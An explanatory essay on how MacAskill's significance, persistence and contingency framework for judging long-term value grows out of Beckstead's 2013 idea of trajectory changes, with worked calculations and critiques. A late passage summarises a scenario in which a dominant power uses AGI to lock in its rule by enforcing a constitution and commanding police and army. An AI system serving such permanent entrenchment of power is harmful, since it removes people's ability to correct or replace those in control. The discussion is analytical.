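# Origins of MacAskill's significance, persistence and contingency framework in Beckstead's idea of trajectory changes

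## What Beckstead meant by a trajectory change

The philosopher William MacAskill judges the long-term value of an event by three factors. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines significance as the average value per unit of time that a feature of the world contributes, persistence as how long the feature lasts, and contingency as how much of the feature's value one can attribute to a particular decision or other originating event. These factors trace back to a dissertation that Nick Beckstead submitted at Rutgers University in May 2013. MacAskill read every chapter of it, and his notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022) credit Beckstead with coining the term "trajectory change".

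In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that, from a global perspective, nothing matters more in expectation than making the best of "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions or even trillions of years. He calls this thesis unconventional. "In expectation" refers to expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives therefore has the same expected value as saving ten for certain. By a global perspective Beckstead means priorities for the world as a whole, which may differ from what a given person should do, and "our descendants" include any valuable successors to the human species.

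Beckstead argues that humanity may survive for a very long time, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people could do now would shift the course of that future by a "not-ridiculously-small" fraction, and he counts making it one millionth better as enough. Even a millionth of an astronomical value outweighs nearly everything else that people can achieve.

Much of the argument depends on the first step. In a July 2013 interview, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013), Beckstead said that he could have defended the claim about humanity's potential impact on the distant future more thoroughly, and that he held back partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy". In the dissertation, too, he says that he is not very confident in the thesis and asks only that people take it more seriously than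 they do. MacAskill did so, and in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) name the dissertation as a precedent for their own argument.

### The trajectory as a collection of graphs

In section 1.1.2 Beckstead asks how people alive now could affect the far future. He starts with an ordinary good deed, curing a child's blindness. The child has a better life and may become a more productive worker, the parents have more free time, and the school spends less on the child's education. These changes benefit other people, who in turn benefit others. If these ripple effects compound as economies have over the last two hundred years, they may eventually be much larger than the benefit to the child.

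Another route is to prevent an existential catastrophe, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential risk of x per cent lowers the expected value of the future by x per cent, so removing the risk restores that value.

Beckstead points out that preventing catastrophe is only one way to raise the value of the whole future by a fraction. If people passed on slightly better moral values to their children, the result might be similar, because they could leave a small, persistent change in social norms, political systems or other traditions. Better values might also lower the risk of catastrophe, but the benefit he has in mind does not depend on that, because civilisation could go a little better throughout even if it lasted no longer.

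Beckstead describes such effects in terms of the world's development trajectory, or trajectory for short, which is a rough summary of how the future will unfold over time. The summary covers whatever matters on a large scale, such as people's wealth and happiness, their technologies, the development of science and culture, and how well things are going all things considered. Beckstead suggests picturing a collection of graphs, each with time on the horizontal axis and one of these variables on the vertical. He concedes in a footnote that if the future is not deterministic enough, there may be no single trajectory, and "probability distribution over possible trajectories" would be more accurate, but he uses the shorter term because the longer one is cumbersome.

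With the graphs in place, Beckstead sorts the benefits of doing good into three kinds:

- Proximate benefits are the fairly short-run, fairly predictable ones that people usually have in mind, such as the cured child's better life.
- Speeding up development means that the world moves along its trajectory more quickly. Saving a child's life might make a country's economy develop very slightly faster, or bring some innovation forward. On the graphs, the lines keep their shape and shift to the left.
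- A trajectory change alters the lines themselves, slightly or significantly. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the extreme example. Towards the other end Beckstead puts the destruction of a dolphin species "that we really loved", after which the world would go on much as before, with one thing missing from it.

In chapter 3, Beckstead roughly estimates that humanity has at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. This gives an expected duration of at least 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead assumes that what a period adds to the value of history does not depend on how good other periods are, so one can add up the values of the periods. Counted this way, the reduction is at least a hundred times better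 than making the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. Speeding up development does poorly by the same measure, because people now could probably advance progress by decades at best.

Beckstead notes that these comparisons leave out ripple effects, which matter because a single action can produce more than one kind of benefit. He gives a rough example in which the next hundred years carry a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, such a war has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a major nuclear war, and a major nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If getting through this period in 99 years made the initial war 1 per cent less likely, the year gained would lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million, which is worth 100 expected years. He grants that someone else's figures might show faster development raising the risk by as much,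 but he doubts that the effects cancel out. If they do not, the main value or harm of speeding up development may come from the resulting trajectory change.

### Path dependence and historical contingency

Beckstead relates trajectory changes to two existing ideas. One is path dependence, which he says occurs when people could easily have arranged some aspect of the world one way, but something in the past led them to arrange it another way, and switching is now hard or impossible. His example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout happened to suit typewriter makers. Many people learned to type on it, and most people benefit from using the same kind of keyboard. *Path Dependence* (Page 2006) traces the concept to 1985 work by the economist Paul David, and to the idea that a small initial advantage or a few minor random shocks could alter the course of history.

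Beckstead cites political science as evidence that the pattern extends beyond keyboards. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains path dependence by increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. He argues that such processes are likely to be prevalent in politics. In the passage Beckstead quotes, Pierson holds that small or contingent events may have large consequences, and that courses of action, once introduced, "can be almost impossible to reverse".

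Beckstead is interested in effects that last much longer than the standard examples of path dependence, such as the keyboard layout and ordinary politics. There is an obvious reason to doubt that any effects last that long. If people today can fix a problem, people in the future presumably could too. Beckstead accepts this as a general rule but describes two ways it could fail. Values or social norms may change so that later people don't agree that the problem is a problem, or a standard may become so entrenched that replacing it is no longer worthwhile. He claims only that various aspects of the far future could depend on what happens now, and does not expect it to inherit present institutions unchanged. This makes long persistence believable, but it does not show that anything besides extinction has effects that last for millions of years.

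The other idea is historical contingency, and the standard example is Thomas Edison. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later. The existence of light bulbs is therefore not historically contingent, and the most obvious benefits of Edison's work are proximate benefits and benefits from speeding up development. In effect, these benefits last only until the date when someone else would have invented the light bulb. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of many other technologies, including computers, candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press.

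He contrasts these with the rise of Christianity, the creation of the US Constitution and the influence of Marxism, which he gives as potential examples of contingent events that changed the course of history. Aspects of Christian morality still influence the world, but it was contingent that exactly those aspects became part of a dominant world religion, so he counts the death of Jesus and Paul's writing of his epistles as trajectory changes. A specific set of men deliberated over the Constitution, and it could easily have been different. Now that it exists in its legal and historical setting, it is hard to alter, which makes the change "somewhat self-reinforcing".

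Two of MacAskill's three factors, contingency and persistence, already appear in these pages, though without a formula. Beckstead treats the Constitution as important for the long term because it could have been otherwise and has been hard to undo since. The light bulb has lasted well enough but was not contingent. Beckstead does not measure either property. He uses contingency mainly to sort cases, with the light bulb on one side and Christianity on the other, and has no unit for saying that one event was twice as contingent as another.

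### Bostrom's maxipok rule and Beckstead's objection

Bostrom had already drawn a more specific lesson from the size of the future. In the abstract of *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he observed that every year of delay in colonising the universe means losing a very large number of lives worth living, but concluded that utilitarians should care more about the safety of development, meaning the probability that colonisation eventually happens, than about its pace. He later proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one in which no existential catastrophe occurs.

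Beckstead agrees with Bostrom that reducing existential risk is more important, in itself, than proximate benefits or faster development. In section 3.3.5 he argues that the rule does not follow from this, because those are only two of the alternatives. Persistent changes in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better or worse. None of these changes is a drastic loss of potential, so they fall outside Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe. When the risk of catastrophe is low, making the whole future a thousandth better is worth about as much as cutting that risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Beckstead grants that actually preventing a catastrophe would be better than making a smaller change, but says the smaller change "may be significantly easier". He therefore prefers a more general rule, to produce positive trajectory changes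 and avoid negative ones, which includes preventing existential catastrophes.

On 27 May 2013, Beckstead took the objection to a wider audience in a post, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead 2013). He repeated much of the dissertation's passage on trajectories almost word for word, now addressing people in the effective altruism community who cited Bostrom as their reason for concentrating on existential risk. He also explained more precisely why the inference fails. Beckstead writes that a problem's being bigger than another is only a weak reason to work on it first, until one has also asked how much effort already goes into each, how tractable each is, and how much good additional resources would do.

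Beckstead printed a reply from Bostrom under the post. Bostrom wrote that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one. He also warned that weakening a principle makes it safer, but eventually reduces it to "do what is best", which is true but useless. His main point was that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Beckstead agreed that whether futures divide this way was a key question. If surviving civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome, small changes made now will make little difference in the long run, and maxipok is roughly right. If they can settle into many different lasting states,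 which one they reach may matter a great deal.

MacAskill has since defended Beckstead's side of this dispute at length. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) quotes Bostrom's reply and rejects the assumption that futures fall into two clusters, which it calls "Dichotomy", in part because different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves and use them well or badly. The paper also shows how maxipok could do harm. Suppose a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would lock in a degree of authoritarian control that makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet maxipok still recommends the government.

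The example shows that the rule can go wrong, but it doesn't show that people should work on small trajectory changes instead. To do that, they would have to know which changes to make, and Beckstead himself is doubtful about this. People can list the largest existential risks and look for the best ways to reduce each. Guessing at specific smaller changes seems to him much less effective, because there are so many possibilities and the significance of many of them is unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the persistent effects of Jesus's life. A lasting change was plainly possible when the Constitution was framed, but even then it would have been hard to specify beforehand which concrete measures to take.

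Earlier in the same chapter he calls existential risk reduction potentially the most attractive way of shaping the far future, partly because it works even for people who know very little about that future. He recommends pursuing the smaller changes indirectly, through better education and moral upbringing, better science and political systems, and the spread of humanitarian values. Any of these might create many small improvements that no one could identify in advance. He does not estimate what these measures would cost or how long their effects would last, so his suggestion that smaller changes may be easier to make remains a conjecture.

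## How chapter 2 of What We Owe the Future states the three factors

Nine years after Beckstead contrasted the light bulb with the US Constitution, MacAskill turned that contrast into one of the three quantities he combines in chapter 2 of *What We Owe the Future*: significance, persistence and contingency. His running example is the extinction, around 12,000 years ago, of the glyptodonts, giant armoured mammals of the Americas.

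In this example, MacAskill assumes that human hunters caused the extinctions, which some scientists dispute. He reviews the evidence in the online *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future. Region by region, large mammals disappeared around or after the time humans first arrived, and the extinctions mostly affected the big animals that hunters would have valued. The main rival explanation is climate change, but most of the genera that North America lost had already survived more than twelve similar climate cycles.

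### Glyptodonts and *Jane Eyre*

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill assesses the absence of glyptodonts. The significance of this state of affairs is the average value it adds, which is presumably negative, and depends on how much worse the world is at any one time without them. MacAskill counts the loss of the species for its own sake, the meat and shells that people have gone without, and the effects on ecosystems. The definition doesn't specify how to weigh a lost species against lost meat, so two people could accept it and still disagree about how significant the absence is.

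Persistence is how long this absence lasts. The last glyptodont died in a moment, but glyptodonts have been absent for 12,000 years and, MacAskill writes, "may" remain so until the end of the universe. One of his notes cites Revive & Restore, a group that works on bringing back extinct species.

A state of affairs is contingent to the extent that it depends on a few particular actions. Without those actions, a very contingent change would have happened much later or never. MacAskill guesses that the glyptodonts' extinction was not very contingent. If the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, another group would probably have killed them later. For the species to survive, other groups and their descendants would also have had to spare them.

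MacAskill puts Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* at the other extreme, because without her nobody would ever have written that precise novel. Someone else might well have written a popular novel about a governess, and in general, the more broadly one describes a state of affairs, the less contingent it is. Beckstead's claim about Christianity is similarly narrow, since it concerns the exact form in which Christian morality became dominant. But describing an event narrowly raises its contingency without making it more important. If readers would otherwise have had a similar novel, the fair measure of *Jane Eyre*'s significance is how much better it is than the substitute.

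### Why the factors multiply

Significance is measured in value per year, or another unit of time, and persistence in years, so multiplying them gives the total value of the state of affairs. Contingency is the share of that total to credit to the event. Adding the three factors would make no sense because their units differ, and it would also give a high score to something that lasted forever but made no difference to anyone.

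A state of affairs that adds the same value every year can be drawn as a rectangle on a graph of value against time. Its significance is the height of the rectangle, and its persistence is the width. Its contingency is how much of that width would be missing without the event that brought it about. Beckstead's graphs have the same axes, but they show how well the whole world is going, while MacAskill's rectangle shows only the difference that one state of affairs makes.

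Suppose someone invents something like the light bulb 10 years before anyone else would have, and people then use it for 1,000 years. Without her they would have had it for 990 of those years, so only 1 per cent of its duration is due to her. If the invention is worth 5 units a year, its total value is 5,000 and her share is 50. A constitution that is also worth 5 units a year for 1,000 years, but that nobody else would ever have written, has a contingency of 100 per cent, so its framers get credit for all 5,000.

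If the invention lasted 10,000 years instead, its persistence would be ten times greater, but its contingency would fall to 0.1 per cent, so the inventor's share would still be 50. If the constitution lasted ten times as long, its value would be ten times greater. So the fact that something has lasted is not much evidence that its originator had a large long-term effect, unless it was also contingent.

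MacAskill adds two cautions in the notes to *What We Owe The Future*. He finds it helpful to assume that the universe has an end date, such as the disappearance of the last black hole within reach, because otherwise some states of affairs would persist forever and have infinite total value, however slight their significance. Beckstead devoted two chapters to a related paradox. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, no matter how small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Beckstead had no solution, and MacAskill's end date avoids the paradox without solving it. MacAskill also cautions that when the factors are uncertain, multiplying their expected values does not in general give the expected value of their product, though he doesn't think this matters much for the book's purposes.

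### What the documents show about the debt

In his acknowledgements Beckstead thanks "Will McAskill (formerly Will Crouch)" for "great feedback" on every chapter. Part II of *What We Owe the Future* is titled "Trajectory Changes", a term MacAskill credits to Beckstead in his notes.

MacAskill gives a different origin for the three factors. In another note to *What We Owe The Future*, he writes that he and Aron Vallinder created the significance, persistence, contingency (SPC) framework and that Teruji Thomas developed it further. He adds that it fits well with importance, tractability and neglectedness, the test that effective altruists use to compare problems. He doesn't mention Beckstead there. Neither do MacAskill and colleagues in their technical report, although they credit Holden Karnofsky with the older test and Owen Cotton-Barratt with a formal version of it. So there is written evidence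 of a debt to Beckstead for the idea of a trajectory change, but the only evidence of one for the three factors is that one of the two people who devised them had read his dissertation closely.

Beckstead's wording is still some evidence of a link. Right after discussing historical contingency, he writes that "very persistent trajectory changes" short of existential catastrophe could have "great significance" for the far future. MacAskill's three terms, or close variants, all appear within about a page. But they are common words, and by "significance" Beckstead means overall importance, not value per year.

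Some of the examples also overlap with Beckstead's. MacAskill and colleagues mention QWERTY keyboards as a feature one could assess, but the keyboard is a standard example of path dependence that they could have found in many places. The overlap in chapter 2 is slightly stronger evidence, because the chapter's notes cover both the US Constitution and the early Christian Bible, and Beckstead had cited the Constitution and the rise of Christianity together as contingent events.

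MacAskill also uses the Constitution to illustrate a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", in which something is easy to shape at first and hard to change later. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, he says that even the most recent amendment, the twenty-seventh, was "something of a fluke". James Madison proposed it in 1789, but too few states ratified it. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a Texas undergraduate, argued in a term paper that the states could still ratify it. He got a C and began writing to senators, and by 1992 enough states had ratified the amendment.

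### Two meanings of "trajectory change"

MacAskill uses "trajectory change" more narrowly than Beckstead did. According to the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, Beckstead's version covered any permanent or very long-lasting change to the world's value. With Beckstead's agreement, MacAskill restricts the term to long-lasting changes in the average value of civilisation over time, and leaves out changes to how long civilisation lasts. This excludes preventing extinction, which was Beckstead's extreme example of a trajectory change. MacAskill calls it "civilisational safeguarding" and gives it a separate part of the book, with chapters on extinction, collapse and stagnation.

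The three factors cover both kinds of change. In the case of survival, the state of affairs is the existence of civilisation. Its significance is how good civilisation is in an average year, its persistence is the number of years it lasts, and its contingency is how far those years depend on, say, the treaty that prevented a war. The framework is therefore as broad as the original meaning of "trajectory change", although MacAskill uses the term more narrowly.

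In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill explains why he separates trajectory changes from preventing extinction. He estimates that the expected value of civilisation continuing is less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future that people could feasibly achieve. If extinction is 0 and that best future is 100, preventing extinction gains less than 1 point, which leaves more than 99 to be gained by making the future better. He concludes that trajectory changes have over a hundred times the potential upside, though he adds that it is often less clear how to make progress on them.

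That ratio depends heavily on his pessimism. His colleague Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophe for a few centuries, it has about an even chance of reaching something close to the best possible future. On Ord's view, survival would be worth around 50 points or more, and the hundredfold advantage would disappear. Beckstead and Bostrom had disagreed over much the same question in 2013.

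### Keyboards and values

MacAskill also differs from Beckstead about which kinds of things can last. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he said he had looked into technological lock-in and found "approximately zero" plausible examples. He doubts even the claim that the QWERTY keyboard has persisted despite a better layout designed by August Dvorak. MacAskill says there are no good arguments that Dvorak's layout is superior, and that the ones people repeat came from Dvorak himself, "a good self-publicist".

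If QWERTY and Dvorak are about equally good, QWERTY's dominance has almost no significance. If Dvorak is better, QWERTY shouldn't persist for long on the timescales that interest MacAskill, because typists would have to relearn only once and would benefit ever after. He says that someone who expected to type for a million years would probably take the time to set up the keyboard properly.

This argument largely answers Beckstead's worry that an entrenched standard may be too expensive to replace. His worry about changed values still stands, because people who hold a bad value don't want to replace it, however much time they have. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says the two main ways to affect the long-term future are to make sure that there is one and to improve the values and ideas that guide it. He also grants that preserving information and species has a "very mild benefit".

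Changes in values must still be contingent. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, doubts that any historical example in the book convincingly meets all three criteria. He examines the abolition of slavery, which MacAskill discusses at greatest length. In other rights movements, many people seem to have had the same ideas around the same time, so Plant thinks such changes were contingent on a scale of decades. Even if the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years, which he considers generous, he finds this "disappointingly short-term" as evidence that people can shape the next million years. In MacAskill's terms, if slavery then stays abolished for a million years, 0.03 per cent of that period is due to the abolitionists.

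In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill quotes a historian who supports his view, Christopher Leslie Brown, who calls the British antislavery movement "a historical accident" that might never have occurred. MacAskill also reports David Eltis's opposing view that the general drift towards liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition at least very likely. If Brown is right, and nothing else would have ended slavery, the contingency is close to 100 per cent. The estimate can therefore vary by a factor of more than 3,000 depending on what would have happened without the movement, which nobody can observe.

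### Hyde's objection

Plant accepts the three criteria and asks whether anything meets them. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects to the framework itself, which he considers basically a simplified version of Jeremy Bentham's "felicific calculus", a method of adding up pleasures and pains. Bentham scored a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, whether it would lead to more pleasures ("fecundity") or to pains (a lack of "purity"), and how many people it affected. On Hyde's reading, significance combines intensity with the number of people, persistence is duration, contingency is certainty, and MacAskill has dropped the rest. Hyde adds that this sort of calculation was already problematic in the eighteenth century and that MacAskill does not address the problems.

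The comparison fails for contingency, because certainty is how likely a result is and contingency is how far it depended on a particular event. The glyptodonts are certainly extinct, but MacAskill thinks this hardly depended on the people who killed the last of them. He accounts for probability through expected value, which Hyde treats as a separate calculation. The omissions are also less serious than they look. MacAskill and colleagues count what a feature promotes as well as its value in itself, which covers fecundity and purity. MacAskill leaves out nearness on principle, because he holds that a harm is equally bad whenever it happens.

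Hyde also complains that MacAskill neglects repetition. If a measure is sure to work but lasts only a hundred years, the next generation can enact it again. Contingency offers a way to deal with this. Today's decision gets credit for one century if later generations would adopt the measure anyway, and for their centuries too if they would adopt it only because of today's example. But the framework doesn't help anyone judge which of these is true. MacAskill and colleagues call the framework a heuristic, suggest that rough estimates can be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and accept that one may sometimes want a different framework.

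### Whether effects can last

Hyde also has doubts about persistence. He asks whether anyone can see the influence today of our ancestors from forty thousand years ago, and if not, why present actions should matter in a million years. MacAskill answers this kind of objection in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. His opponents think that, extinction aside, the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over long enough periods. He says that answering them requires effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably influence the expected value of the future.

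The first two conditions are much the same as contingency and persistence. The third resembles significance but also requires foresight, and lack of foresight was Beckstead's main worry about working on smaller trajectory changes. Despite these similarities, MacAskill does not present the conditions as a restatement of the 2022 framework.

MacAskill argues that history could still settle into a lasting state despite its constant flux so far, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Past rulers died, and they could not fix the values of the next generation or set up institutions to reliably carry out their wishes. In the Forethought essay, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, could remove these limits. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put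 it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. The power could then periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The rulers would not need permanent control at the start. If they were secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have done something similar. The liberal values in their Constitution have survived in recognisable form and gained power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligent AI, and AI-enforced institutions embody those values, the values could last for an extremely long time. Beckstead's example would then have the kind of persistence that he could only suggest in 2013.

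MacAskill also argues in the essay that extinction is less of a special case than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 per cent. Even if none did, he gives around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Civilisation here is therefore less contingent on human survival than it seems. If the replacements would be as good as humanity in expectation, he suggests, reducing extinction risk might be worth 75 per cent less. Beckstead's estimate that a one-in-a-million cut in the risk adds 10,000 expected years would then fall to 2,500.

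How likely all this is depends on whether AGI arrives and whether people use it to entrench themselves. For AGI's arrival, MacAskill cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. For entrenchment, he lists historical purges, from the crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars in medieval France to those of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. The list is good evidence that rulers try to make their ideas permanent, but it does little to show that they succeed, since the last three regimes have all ended. The argument therefore depends on AGI letting rulers succeed where those regimes failed.

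Plant had already said of the book that appeals to AGI sounded "worryingly like special pleading", because people may always think their own time is special. The essay partly answers this by describing mechanisms that no earlier period had. MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He argues more convincingly that the effects of some choices will last than that we can predict which choices would be better. He gives reasons to expect especially bad results from a global dictator, since the people who seize that much power are more likely to be sadists or psychopaths. But it is much harder to tell beforehand which option would be better for other choices that might last just as long, such as how to divide star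 systems among the first groups to settle them.

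## The formal definitions and their link to importance, tractability and neglectedness

The light bulb and the constitution are easy to compare because each is worth 5 units every year. Most things vary in value over time. A legal code, for example, may be worth more as more people come to live under it, in which case an extra year at the end of its life does more good than an extra year at the start. In their technical report, MacAskill and colleagues define the three factors so that they also cover features whose value changes.

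### Three ratios whose product is the change in value

Call the feature F, and call the event that may have helped to bring it about E. V is the total value that F contributes if E happens, and T is how long F then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the differences that E makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. The factors are:

- Sig = ΔV/ΔT
- Per = T
- Con = ΔT/T

Multiplying the three ratios cancels ΔT and T, leaving ΔV, the value that the event added. This is only arithmetic, so its usefulness depends on whether people find the ratios easier to estimate than ΔV.

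MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a feature whose potential contribution doubles every period. Without the event, the feature would be present in periods 2 and 3; with the event, it is also present in periods 1 and 4.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the feature is present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event | yes | yes | yes | yes |

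With the event, the feature lasts four periods and contributes 15. Without it, the feature would last two periods and contribute 6. So T is 4, ΔT is 2 and ΔV is 9. Significance is 9/2, persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2. Their product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9. Adding up the contributions in periods 1 and 4 also gives 9.

The significance of 4.5 is the average over only the two periods that the event added. The feature's average value per period is 3.75 with the event and 3 without it. Chapter 2 of the book describes significance as the average value that a state of affairs adds, so someone who had read only that chapter would probably use 3.75 and get a product of 7.5, which is a sixth too low. MacAskill and colleagues accept either average as a rough approximation.

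### Improvements that add no time

These definitions suit events that make a feature last longer, which is where MacAskill and colleagues say they make the most intuitive sense. The definitions fail for an event that makes something better without prolonging it, which is what Beckstead meant by a small trajectory change.

Suppose civilisation will last a million years whatever people do now, and is worth 100 units a year. Someone spreads better norms, which raise this to 100.1 units a year. Over the whole future, the norms add 100,000 units of value, but they don't make civilisation last any longer. If the feature is civilisation, ΔT is zero, so significance is 100,000 divided by zero, which is undefined.

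If an event changes both quality and duration, the ratios exist but can be very odd. For example, if civilisation becomes worth 120 units a year but lasts only 900,000 years, its total value rises from 100 million to 108 million. ΔV is then 8 million and ΔT is minus 100,000 years, so significance is minus 80 units a year and contingency is minus one ninth. The product of significance, persistence and contingency is still 8 million, but a significance of minus 80 doesn't usefully describe a civilisation worth 120 a year.

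Treating the improvement itself as the feature solves the problem. The better norms add 0.1 units a year for a million years, and if nobody else would ever have spread them, their contingency is 1. The product is then 100,000, as it should be. If others would have spread the same norms 10,000 years later, contingency falls to 1 per cent and the product to 1,000. A few weeks after the book appeared, a reader took the same approach in a set of diagrams, *Visualizations of the significance - persistence - contingency framework* (Jakob, 2022). They show significance as the amount by which an action raises the value of civilisation, and persistence as the time before that value returns to its old path. In the diagrams, humanity's expected end date is the same with or without the action.

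So the framework can assess small trajectory changes, but only if people choose the feature carefully. For the same event, they get a sensible answer if they ask about "the extra value from better norms", but no answer if they ask about "civilisation".

MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative that avoids the problem. Persistence stays the same, significance becomes the plain average, and contingency becomes the share of the feature's value that is due to the event:

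- Sig′ = V/T
- Per′ = T
- Con′ = ΔV/V

In the four-period example, this gives 15/4 × 4 × 9/15 = 9. For the better norms, significance is 100.1 units a year, persistence is a million years and contingency is about 0.1 per cent, which again gives 100,000. The two versions agree when a feature contributes a fixed amount per unit of time and the event does not change that amount.

The alternative's advantage is that significance no longer depends on what would have happened otherwise, but MacAskill and colleagues admit that it makes contingency harder to estimate. One can work out how much of the light bulb's duration is due to its inventor from just the date when someone else would have invented it. But working out what share of civilisation's value is due to a set of norms requires knowing how much good the norms do, which is nearly what one set out to estimate.

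For small changes, though, the new contingency equals the proportional change in the feature's average value plus the proportional change in its duration, which may be easier to judge separately. A policy that made each year of civilisation 0.1 per cent better and made civilisation last 0.2 per cent longer would have a contingency of about 0.3 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues add a third term for changes in the probability that the feature exists at all. Their example is civilisation's survival beyond this millennium. The sum therefore covers both preventing extinction and making the future slightly better, which are the two ends of Beckstead's range of trajectory changes.

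### Multiplying averages

MacAskill's caution about multiplying expected values applies to both versions. Suppose a new institution is worth 1 unit a year. There is a 50 per cent chance that it will last 10 years and nobody else would have founded it, and a 50 per cent chance that it will last 1,000 years but someone else would have founded an equivalent one 10 years later. The founder adds 10 units either way, so the expected value is 10. But average persistence is 505 years and average contingency is 50.5 per cent, and multiplying these gives about 255.

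MacAskill and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to calculate ΔV for each possible outcome and then take the average. The second is to use expected values in the definitions themselves, so that contingency is the expected time due to the event divided by the expected total time. In this example contingency is then 10/505, or about 2 per cent, and multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives 1 × 505 × 10/505 = 10. The mistake is large here because the institution is least contingent when it lasts longest. Many inventions probably follow the same pattern, since a very useful device will last and many people will be trying to invent it.

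### Karnofsky's three questions

MacAskill and colleagues use Karnofsky's importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework to assess how hard it would be to bring an event about, which an estimate of the event's value doesn't cover.

In 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell was choosing areas of American policy to work on. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, published that May, its co-founder Karnofsky listed three qualities that made an area promising. Importance was how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large "victory" would bring. Tractability was how likely a victory was, given how entrenched the status quo was. Crowdedness, the opposite of neglectedness, was how much of the existing advocacy was pushing for similar goals.

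Karnofsky looked for areas that clearly stood out on one of these qualities and did relatively well on the others. He did not multiply the qualities or put numbers on them. He thought GiveWell could distinguish an enormously important area from a reasonably important or relatively unimportant one, but could say little more with confidence. He also saw that the qualities overlapped. Estimating the value of a large victory requires some idea of which victories are possible, and gaps in existing efforts are a reason to hope for progress.

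In the comments on GiveWell's blog, Robert Wiblin proposed also measuring how confident GiveWell could be that it was pushing policy in the right direction. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered but kept it off the list because he would not call a cause outstanding on that basis. Wiblin's point also applies to the SPC framework, because if nobody can tell whether a lasting change will be good or bad, its expected significance may be close to zero, however persistent and contingent it is.

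### The formal version of ITN

Owen Cotton-Barratt later turned the three qualities into quantities that one can multiply. In a talk at Oxford, Cotton-Barratt (2016) started from the value of a little extra work on a problem and split it into three parts:

- Scale, or importance, is the value of solving an extra 1 per cent of the problem.
- Tractability is how much of a solution one gets for a given proportional increase in work.
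- Uncrowdedness, or neglectedness, is 1 divided by the total amount of work.

He called the split "mathematically trivial", because the added terms cancel out, but argued that the parts are easier to interpret and measure. Because the parts are multiplied together, a very low score on any one of them is enough to rule out a problem. For example, a working perpetual motion machine would be extremely valuable and hardly anyone is trying to build one, but the problem is not tractable.

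All three SPC factors are part of importance. MacAskill and colleagues use X for progress on a problem and W for the work done on it. Importance is the expected value that a little more X adds to the whole world. Significance, persistence and contingency together give an estimate of how much of that value comes through a single feature of the world. In the simplest case, importance is the sum of these estimates over every feature that the progress affects. The SPC framework doesn't include W, so it can be used to show that a treaty would be very valuable, but not whether anyone should spend a career on it.

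If the event worth 9 units in the four-period example corresponds to one point of progress on some problem, and this progress affects no other feature, importance is 9 units per point. If the progress also made another feature worse by 2 units, importance would be 7. If progress follows the formula X = 20 log W, using natural logarithms, each further 1 per cent of work adds about 0.2 points, so tractability is 20. After 100 units of work, one more unit is worth 9 × 20 × 1/100 = 1.8. After 1,000, it is worth 0.18. The problem is still as important and, in Cotton-Barratt's sense, as tractable, but each unit of work achieves a tenth as much.

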